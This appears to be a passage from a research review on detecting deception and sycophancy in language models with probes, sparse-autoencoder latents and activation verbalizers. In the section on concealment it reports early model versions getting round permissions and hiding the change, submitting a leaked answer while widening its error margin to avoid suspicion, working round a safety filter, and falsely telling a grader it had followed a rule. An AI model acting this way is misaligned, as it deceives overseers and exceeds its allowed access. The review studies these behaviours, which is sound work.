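Training on fabrications, omissions and exaggerations together was never the best choice for any of the four test sets, although more variety might be expected to help by making the incidental features of each kind of lie matter less. At the deeper layer, for example, training on fabrications worked best for false claims about the model itself, and training on omissions worked best for both sets on dangerous subjects. This counts somewhat against a single, easily found direction for deception. However, the researchers did no significance tests, and a mixed training set of the same size contains fewer examples of each kind of lie.

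### Latents against raw activations

A sparse autoencoder is supposed to separate concepts that share the same activations, so a probe on its latents might recognise deception more cleanly. Moustafa and colleagues tested this on Gemma-2-27B, with a dictionary of 131,072 latents. They trained linear probes on the latents and on the raw activations of the same layer:

| Kind of lie | Trained on other lies: raw / latents | Trained on the same kind: raw / latents |
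|---|---|---|
| False claim about itself, on instruction | 0.67 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.92 |
| Denying knowledge of the user's gender | 0.51 / 0.46 | 0.77 / 0.78 |
| Contradictory answer on a dangerous subject | 0.48 / 0.48 | 0.61 / 0.61 |
| Denying dangerous knowledge | 0.35 / 0.31 | 0.79 / 0.76 |

The last column again uses the follow-up question. Its scores are almost the same for latents and raw activations, so the autoencoder kept most of the information that separates lies from honest answers in each set. The middle column shows that the autoencoder didn't make that information easier to transfer to new kinds of lie.

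These probes could combine any of the latents, so even the good scores don't show that a single latent tracks deception. If a probe that can use the whole dictionary can't generalise from one kind of lie to another, a single latent labelled "deception" probably can't either.

### Concealment during real misconduct

The strongest evidence for such latents comes from models that misbehaved unprompted. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes what was active inside early versions of the model during such episodes.

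The analysts started from a list of concepts, including deception and reward hacking, and used pairs of contrasting texts to find latents that distinguished each one, rather than relying on automatic labels. They then sampled transcripts from the model's training and flagged those in which a latent's peak activity was in the top 1% of a reference set. A Claude model sorted the flagged transcripts into groups. The pipeline discarded groups in which the model under study was only reading about the concept or writing fiction, and people reviewed the most worrying of the remaining groups.

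This is a sensible way to search for problems, but the need to discard fiction and reading matter shows that some of the latents were active on both. A measure of deception should exclude these cases, but the latents alone don't, so the filter has to use the context to remove them.

A top-1% threshold also produces many false alarms when analysts monitor many latents. With 50 latents that vary independently, about 39% of ordinary transcripts would exceed the threshold on at least one. Because analysts select transcripts by latent activation, they can't use this method to measure how much deception occurs while the latents are inactive.

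Two episodes from internal use of early versions come closer to deception. In one, the model found a way round its permissions and arranged for the change to remove itself afterwards. It wrote that it did this to keep later file comparisons tidy. Latents for strategic manipulation and for concealed or deceptive actions were active as it wrote these steps.

The other episode allows a comparison within a single transcript. The model was told not to read certain records, but a badly worded search accidentally returned one that contained the answer to the task. None of the worrying latents was active during the search. Once the answer appeared, latents for cheating and for having privileged information became active. The model then submitted the leaked answer without saying where it came from, and widened its stated margin of error to make the result look less suspicious. At that point, latents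 for avoiding suspicion and for strategic manipulation were active.

The latents were inactive during an honest accident and active during a cover-up, in the same session and on the same task. This is much better evidence that they track deception than a bluff in a board game, because the model had the relevant information and acted to hide it from the people it was working for. But it is only one case, and the model also reasoned in writing about how plausible its margin of error should look, so the latents may have been responding to those words. A careful reader of that reasoning could also have caught the cover-up without the latents.

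A third episode is less clear. After a safety filter blocked part of a script, the model left that part out but wrote a comment telling the user to add it later. Latents for secrecy and evasion were active, although the text didn't mention either. But a second method, which describes activations in words, suggested that the model represented its workaround as legitimate. Anthropic interprets the latents as tracking the circumvention of a check, not a belief that this was wrong. Since the model stated its plan openly in the comment, "deception" would be a poor name for what the latents detected.

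Anthropic also found that strongly amplifying a latent associated with a forbidden action often suppressed the action. When they turned up a latent for unsafe code, the model became more likely to refuse a dangerous step, and when they turned it down, the model didn't consider the step at all. A deception latent could likewise be correctly labelled even if turning it up made the model more honest. The failure to change the model's lying in the game by steering is therefore weaker evidence against the labels than it seems.

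All these episodes come from early versions, and Anthropic reports that it has not seen such cover-ups in the final version of Mythos Preview.

### Reading activations as text

The second method is the natural language autoencoder, the tool behind the named states in the Mythos 5.1 assessment. If *V* is the model that describes an activation **x** in words (the verbalizer) and *R* is the one that rebuilds it from the description (the reconstructor), training makes this average error small:

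$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\big[\|\mathbf{x}-R(V(\mathbf{x}))\|^2\big]$$

The verbalizer and the reconstructor both start as copies of the model under study. A language model has never received an activation from its own later layers as input, so the verbalizer writes nonsense at first. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues begin by training it on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which they gave a text and asked to imagine what a model reading it would be "thinking about". They then use reinforcement learning to reward descriptions from which the reconstructor can rebuild the activation. Reinforcement learning raises the share of variance explained from 0.3–0.4 to 0.6–0.8.

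The researchers acknowledge that their request for the summaries "deliberately leads the witness". The verbalizer learns from it to write as if it were reporting thoughts, so its descriptions are persuasive whether or not they are accurate.

Many of the details in these descriptions are false. A description of a passage on Korean history, for instance, may name a chronicle that the passage never mentions. Claims about the general theme are more often correct than claims about specifics, and a claim that recurs at several neighbouring tokens is more likely to be true. But researchers can establish this only for claims that they can check against the text, and they have no such reference for claims about an intention to deceive.

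One experiment shows that the word "deception" can mislead. Claude Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning that the tool had returned a different number. Its answer was correct but misreported the tool's result. The description mentioned deception at the token where the model gave its answer, but not before.

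Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpret this as the model registering the discrepancy, not planning to deceive, as the word "deception" alone would suggest. They checked their interpretation by tracing which latents influenced the answer. The model had computed 491 before it called the tool, and this result outweighed the tool's output.

A case from Mythos Preview's training fits the word "deception" better. The model was told not to use a certain programming feature, used it, and added a line stating that it hadn't. According to the descriptions, the line was a way to mislead whoever was grading the work, although the model never wrote that. The case includes a false statement, information that contradicts it, and some evidence of an aim to mislead, though that evidence comes only from the descriptions.

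### What agreement between the methods adds

In both of the Mythos Preview cover-ups, the verbalizer's descriptions agreed with the latents. For example, where a concealment latent was active, the description included the phrase "cleanup to avoid detection". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report strong agreement between the two methods more generally, although they find agreement hard to measure because the descriptions are more specific than the latents' labels.

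Such agreement is a form of convergent validity, and its value depends on whether the methods make the same mistakes. Suppose 1% of a model's turns are deceptive, and each method flags 80% of those and 10% of the rest. A turn that one method flags has about a 7% chance of being deceptive. If both flag it and their errors are unrelated, the chance rises to 39%. If they always make the same errors, it stays at 7%.

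The truth is probably between these extremes. The methods have different designs, but both read activations from the same model. If suspicious-looking code produces an activation similar to those for theft and fraud, the output of both methods is likely to suggest something sinister.

Probes and verbalizers don't always agree, however. When Anthropic looked for evaluation awareness in Mythos Preview, a probe built from contrasting prompts correlated only weakly with the verbalizer's descriptions. Both methods flagged the examples in the system card, so those examples can't show how often the two disagree.

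A comparison with a language model that reads only the transcript would also help. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that a language model given the whole input would probably do well on all their tests of the descriptions. The same may be true of the cover-ups. If a model that reads only the transcript also concludes that the author is hiding something, the latents and descriptions may agree because the transcript would look that way to any reader.

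### The newest system cards

Whether Mythos 5.1 counts as deceptive depends on the definition. Its system card reports that Anthropic's monitoring found no long-horizon strategic deception, such as a sustained plan against the developer. But the card also describes the model as less honest under pressure than recent Claude models, because it more often goes along with instructions to assert things it knows to be false, such as when an operator asks it to tell users falsehoods. A latent labelled "deception" could track either kind of behaviour and miss the other.

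The current models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, date from 9 November 2026. They share an underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). For the Mythos 5.2 card, the judge scoring internal states linked evaluation awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1.

Evaluation awareness is distinct from deception, but it affects how we should interpret deception tests, because a model that recognises a test may behave more honestly than it otherwise would. cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how much, or even in which direction, this awareness changes the model's behaviour. The judge's score can't provide that estimate, because the judge reads the transcript and internal states together but doesn't change the states to see how the behaviour responds.

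A similar score for concealment would also leave the model's aim unclear. If a model deliberately kept a user's password out of a log file, a concealment latent might be active and clearly connected to that choice, so the transcript would get a high score even though the user wanted this behaviour.

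## Is sycophancy one thing to people and one thing in the model?

Sycophancy in a language model is roughly the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model after acknowledging that it was sycophantic. Psychologists have asked people to rate sycophantic conversations and found which judgments correlate, while interpretability researchers have looked for sycophancy in a model's activations. So we can compare a human construct with the internal states named after it.

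### What researchers mean by the word

Google's Gemini ranked as the most sycophantic model tested on SycEval, a benchmark that tests whether models abandon answers when users object, but the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT, which tests how far models validate people who ask for advice. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) use this example in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* to argue that researchers are making a jingle error by measuring different behaviours under one name. Of the 70 papers they reviewed, 44 covered open agreement with a user's checkable errors, 12 covered open praise of the user's abilities or work, and only one covered subtler deference to the user's abilities.

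Other researchers describe a similar confusion. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues found five main ways of measuring sycophancy and noted that current research doesn't check how people perceive it. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) adds that existing classifications leave out emotional alignment with the user. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) defines sycophancy as "active affirmation of user views and reasoning", which includes affirming correct views.

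Ye and colleagues also asked 106 experts to rate 24 behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Abandoning a correct answer under pressure averaged 2.13 and unwarranted praise 1.74, but leaving out feedback that might hurt the user averaged only 0.39, and expressing excitement about the conversation averaged −0.16. Although 94% of the experts agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem, the reliability of a single expert's ratings was only 0.18. The average rating had a reliability of 0.96, mainly because the panel was so large. The formula for Cronbach's alpha gives 0.96 for any 106 raters with a single-rater reliability of 0.18.

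Some of the disagreement was probably about the rating scale. Ratings for correcting the user's errors averaged −1.1, with a standard deviation of 2.1. If all the ratings had been between −3 and 0, the standard deviation could not have exceeded about 1.45, so some experts must have rated correcting the user as sycophantic. They may have misread the scale, since five participants said they were unsure about its negative end.

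### Eight statements about a chatbot

In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) asked people to judge whole conversations, including ones with no right answer. They took nine themes from dictionaries and earlier research and wrote 30 statements about them. In the first study, 291 people each read a conversation about stress and rated how well the statements described the chatbot. Factor analysis suggested three factors, and the researchers looked for statements that reflected one factor strongly and the others weakly. They dropped the statements about sincerity because these caused estimation problems, even though several dictionaries define sycophancy as insincere. They also set aside two statements about disagreement because the chatbots almost never disagreed.

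The second study, with another 291 people, used 16 statements, including ones about disagreement. The researchers had instructed the chatbot either to agree with and flatter the user or to challenge the user's view. This study produced the final eight statements, and a third, with 295 people, tested them on new conversations. Across the 877 people, the statements formed three groups. These are the results of the second study, with ratings from 1 to 5:

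| Factor | What the statements ask about | Flattering chatbot | Challenging chatbot | Correlation with perceived empathy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncritical agreement | Supporting the user's view; not disagreeing; not questioning assumptions | 4.46 | 2.70 | 0.34 |
| Obsequiousness | Excessive flattery; eagerness to please; trying to win the user's favour | 3.82 | 2.17 | 0.09 |
| Excitement | Enthusiasm about the conversation; excitement about the user | 3.93 | 3.51 | 0.45 |

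The factors correlated with each other at 0.27 to 0.62 in the second study and 0.44 to 0.58 in the third. A three-factor model fitted the third study's ratings significantly better than a one-factor model, but a general factor still accounted for about 61% to 70% of the variance in the total score. Rehani and colleagues therefore describe sycophancy as one construct with three parts.

The evidence for a single construct is weaker than it looks, because much of the correlation between uncritical agreement and obsequiousness comes from chatbots that the researchers told to be sycophantic in several ways at once. Scores for the two correlated at 0.61 in the second study and 0.49 in the third. Among conversations with the same kind of chatbot, we estimate correlations of only about 0.22 and 0.27, using the published means and standard deviations and assuming equal groups. Rehani and colleagues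 suggest varying one factor at a time in future work, which would avoid this problem.

Total scores also correlated with perceived empathy, at 0.32 in the second study and 0.24 in the third. Rehani and colleagues suggest that the warmth people want from AI may make it sycophantic. But obsequiousness, the factor closest to the dictionary meaning, was unrelated to empathy in both studies. The correlation came from agreement and from excitement, which the experts in the other survey did not consider sycophantic. Each participant rated both sycophancy and empathy, so a general impression of the chatbot could have affected both ratings.

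Three language models rated all 838 conversations on the scale. Their ratings distinguished the flattering chatbot from the challenging one even more sharply than people's did, and Rehani and colleagues conclude that automated raters can do the job of human ones. However, the models' excitement ratings for the two chatbots differed by about two points, compared with 0.4 for people's. People rated only a sample of the conversations, but a discrepancy this large suggests that an overall impression influenced every answer the models gave. Their ratings are therefore poor evidence of whether the three factors are distinct.

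### Agreement, correctness and praise

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, looked for separate behaviours inside several open models. They used arithmetic and simple factual questions, and each user stated a belief about the answer, such as that 18 − 12 is 5. The model's answer then falls into one of four groups:

| | Correct answer | Incorrect answer |
|---|---|---|
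| Agrees with the user | Genuine agreement | Sycophantic agreement |
| Disagrees with the user | Correct disagreement | Incorrect disagreement |

To avoid mistaking ignorance for sycophancy, they kept only questions that the model could answer when the user expressed no opinion. The model had to answer correctly in at least 40 of 50 attempts and give the correct answer at least 2.7 times the probability of any alternative. They also added exaggerated praise, such as "You are brilliant", to some answers, regardless of whether those answers were correct or agreed with the user.

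They computed a difference-in-means direction for each of genuine agreement, sycophantic agreement and praise, using the activation at the end of the answer. In layers 20 to 30 of Qwen3-30B, these directions separated sycophantic from genuine agreement with an AUROC above 0.97 (guessing would give 0.5). In early layers, the model's activations separated agreement from disagreement, but not sycophantic from genuine agreement.

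The directions changed in the same way. The cosine similarity between the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement was about 0.99 in early layers, fell to about 0.07 by layer 25, and rose moderately after layer 30. The praise direction was nearly perpendicular to both throughout, with a similarity below 0.2. Four other models, ranging from 4 to 70 billion parameters, showed the same general pattern.

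Vennemeyer and colleagues interpret this as evidence against a single, overactive agreement feature. But two simpler components could produce the same numbers. Suppose the activation has a component **a** for agreeing with the user and a perpendicular component **t** for giving a true answer. Apart from a shared average, the activation is then **a** + **t** for genuine agreement, **a** − **t** for sycophantic agreement, and −**a** + **t** or −**a** − **t** for the two kinds of disagreement. If the four groups are equally large, subtracting the average of the other three gives directions proportional to **a** + **t** and **a** − **t**. Their cosine similarity is

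$$\frac{\|\mathbf{a}\|^2-\|\mathbf{t}\|^2}{\|\mathbf{a}\|^2+\|\mathbf{t}\|^2}$$

This is 0.99 when **t** is 7% as long as **a**, and 0.07 when it is 93% as long. The model could therefore keep one agreement component throughout while it works out whether the answer is true. The researchers evidently scripted the sycophantic answers, since the unsteered model almost never answered these questions sycophantically. So the activations may record that an answer is false without showing anything specific to trying to please. Vennemeyer and colleagues leave open how sycophantic agreement relates to honesty and deception.

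### What steering adds

On the same kinds of questions, adding the sycophantic direction to Qwen3-30B increased agreement with false claims by 17 percentage points on average across layers. The largest side effect on the other behaviours averaged 1 point. Subtracting the genuine direction reduced agreement with true claims by 9 points and also had little effect on the other behaviours.

A single direction for agreeing with the user could produce these results, even though they look like a double dissociation. Before steering, the model accepted all the true claims and almost none of the false ones, so making it more agreeable could only increase agreement with false claims, and making it less agreeable could only reduce agreement with true ones.

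Questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, give a better test, because the model started by accepting many false claims. The percentages are shares of all its answers:

| Change to Qwen3-30B | Agrees with a false claim | Agrees with a true claim |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.8% | 6.2% |
| Subtract the sycophantic direction | 45.3% | 6.0% |
| Add the sycophantic direction | 52.7% | 6.3% |
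| Subtract the genuine direction | 49.6% | 5.3% |
| Add the genuine direction | 50.7% | 9.1% |
| Add or subtract the praise direction | 50.0% | 6.2% |

The effects are small, but each agreement direction mainly changes its own kind of agreement. This is evidence against a single agreement direction, though it fits the account with separate components for agreement and truth. In longer conversations in which users kept pressing a false belief, adding the sycophantic direction made the model give in 0.26 turns earlier, compared with 0.02 for the genuine direction.

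Vennemeyer and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only three behaviours and used only linear methods. They also had no realistic benchmark for praise. To measure the effect of steering on praise, they had the model complete a sentence beginning "you are" and used a classifier to rate the adjective, a task quite different from spontaneous flattery.

### How well the structures match

People's ratings of agreement and flattery were correlated, while the model's directions for agreement and praise were nearly perpendicular. These results are compatible because a model with perpendicular directions for praise and agreement could still do both in the same conversations. The cosine measures only the angle between the directions, not how often the two behaviors rise and fall together across conversations, as a correlation would.

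The parts match only loosely:

| Factor in people's ratings | Nearest direction tested | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Uncritical agreement | Genuine and sycophantic agreement | The scale never asks whether the user was right |
| Obsequiousness | Praise | Two of the three statements concern wanting to please, not praise |
| Excitement | None | Nobody has tested a counterpart |

If the two-component account is correct, the raters' agreement factor most closely matches **a**, which we get by adding the two agreement directions. Their difference gives **t**, which has no counterpart on the scale. A chatbot that rightly supports a user's view can receive the same agreement score as one that supports an obvious mistake.

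It is a coincidence that both studies divide sycophancy into three parts. Vennemeyer and colleagues chose three behaviours in advance because they were easy to define. Rehani and colleagues estimated the number from ratings, but their result depends on which statements they wrote and kept, much as the number of latent classes depends on an analyst's choices.

*Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) examined a different set of three kinds of sycophancy. A model responded to 948 social situations while playing someone who agrees out of warmth, to win approval, or to avoid conflict. From layer 14 onward, a simple classifier identified the motive perfectly from the activations, while a language model that read only the answers was right 57.8% of the time. But the instructions differed between motives, and that alone could explain the differences in activations.

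Without those instructions, the classifier was still 96.7% accurate, but it may have recognised the type of situation instead of a motive. A stronger result is that a classifier transferred between the two settings with 81.7% accuracy after correction for their average difference. All three motives also shared a dominant direction and differed only in smaller ones. Sycophancy therefore looks more unified when researchers divide it by motive than when they divide it into agreement and praise.

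Sycophantic agreement may itself have several mechanisms. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) found that a user's stated opinion and a bare "Are you sure?" act on the model through different attention heads, the components that move information between tokens.

### Deferring to the user or to any source

Sycophancy implies special treatment of the user, but models also accept false claims from other sources. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) added false claims to factual questions and varied who made them. Models accepted a claim far more often from a credible outside source than from the user. It made little difference whether the user or only a private grader would see the answer, which is evidence against the view that models accept false claims simply to win approval.

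The researchers then looked for the weights behind this behaviour in two small open models. They used only examples of sycophancy to choose 1,000 of each model's billions of weights, then set those weights to zero. The models gave in to users less often and kept most of their general abilities. But they also became less responsive to reliable sources, even when the source was correcting a mistake.

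When the researchers instead chose weights using examples with reliable sources, about a third were the same as those chosen for sycophancy. Repeating the sycophancy selection with new examples gave an overlap of 70% to 85%, so the sycophancy and reliable-source sets share many weights but are not identical. The label "sycophantic agreement" therefore has a discriminant validity problem, because part of what it describes is a general tendency to accept claims in the prompt.

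Vennemeyer and colleagues, by contrast, could reduce sycophantic agreement without harming genuine agreement. The results may differ because their tests of genuine agreement mostly used answers the model already knew, so it didn't have to learn anything from the user, whereas Shapira and colleagues tested whether the model would correct an answer it had got wrong. Shapira and colleagues also found no consistent sign that removing the weights reduced overly positive feedback or excessive validation, which supports treating these as separate behaviours.

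### When praise is undeserved

The praise direction may also be misnamed. Vennemeyer and colleagues counted all the praise in their 2025 experiment as sycophantic, because they had introduced the user as a professor asking easy questions. They compared this praise with neutral remarks but not with deserved praise, so the direction may detect praise in general.

The group's later study, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, measures whether praise is excessive. "Great job" may be appropriate for a five-year-old who solves a sum but not for an engineer. If *V* is the quality of the user's contribution and *E* the quality expected of that user, the deserved amount of praise is

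$$W=\frac{\alpha}{1+e^{-(\beta_0+\beta(V-E))}}$$

where human judgments determine α, β₀ and β. Praise counts as excessive only to the extent that the observed amount exceeds *W*. The full method calculates this separately for praise of the person, their effort and their work, then combines the results.

This score matched the researchers' judgments of excessive praise with an AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.85 for the amount of praise alone. On labels from two experienced teachers, the figures were 0.84 and 0.76. The teachers had received only a definition of praise, which suggests that people outside the project recognise the concept too. But the teachers agreed only moderately with each other (a chance-corrected agreement of 0.58), and how much praise counts as excessive depends partly on norms.

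Excessive praise was much more common where quality is hard to judge. It appeared in 54% of GPT-5.4's answers about moral reasoning and 42% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's, but in 0.3% of Claude's answers about chemistry. Most of the praise was for the user's work rather than the user, so a direction trained on "You are brilliant" could miss much of it.

To test the 2025 direction, researchers could give a child and an engineer identical praise for solving the same sum. If both instances of praise score the same on the direction, "praise" is a better name for it than "sycophantic praise".

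### Scoring the same conversations

Nobody has compared the two structures directly by scoring the same conversations with both human raters and model directions. Rehani and colleagues' 838 conversations would be a start, but running them through another model would only show how that model represents sycophancy in text it reads. To study the model's own sycophancy, researchers need activations recorded while it writes its replies.

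Researchers could have an open model talk with users who are sometimes right and sometimes wrong, and vary the model's agreement, praise and enthusiasm separately. Two levels of each, with the user either right or wrong, would give 16 kinds of conversation. Some further conversations should contain no instructions about style, since a direction might otherwise respond to the instruction rather than the style. The researchers would also need a new direction for excitement, and should fix all the directions before seeing any ratings.

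People would then rate the conversations on the eight statements without knowing the model's scores. Each conversation would need several raters. If the raters agreed as little as the experts in Ye and colleagues' survey did, about 18 would be needed per conversation for a reliability of 0.8. Readers of real conversations may agree more.

| Possible result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Agreement ratings follow **a** but not **t** | People are judging agreement, while the model also registers whether the answer is true |
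| Agreement ratings change when raters learn that the user was wrong | Correctness matters to people, but the scale doesn't tell them about it |
| The praise direction scores deserved and undeserved praise equally, but obsequiousness ratings differ | The direction detects praise, not flattery |
| Changing only the praise raises people's ratings on all three factors | Some of the unity comes from the raters' overall impression |
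| One direction predicts all three factors even among conversations of the same kind | The model may have a common state of trying to please |

As a baseline, the researchers should also have a language model predict the ratings from the text alone. They could then steer the model along each direction and have new people rate the results. If adding the praise direction raised obsequiousness ratings but not agreement ratings, and adding the agreement directions did the reverse, the separation inside the model would correspond to one that people can see.
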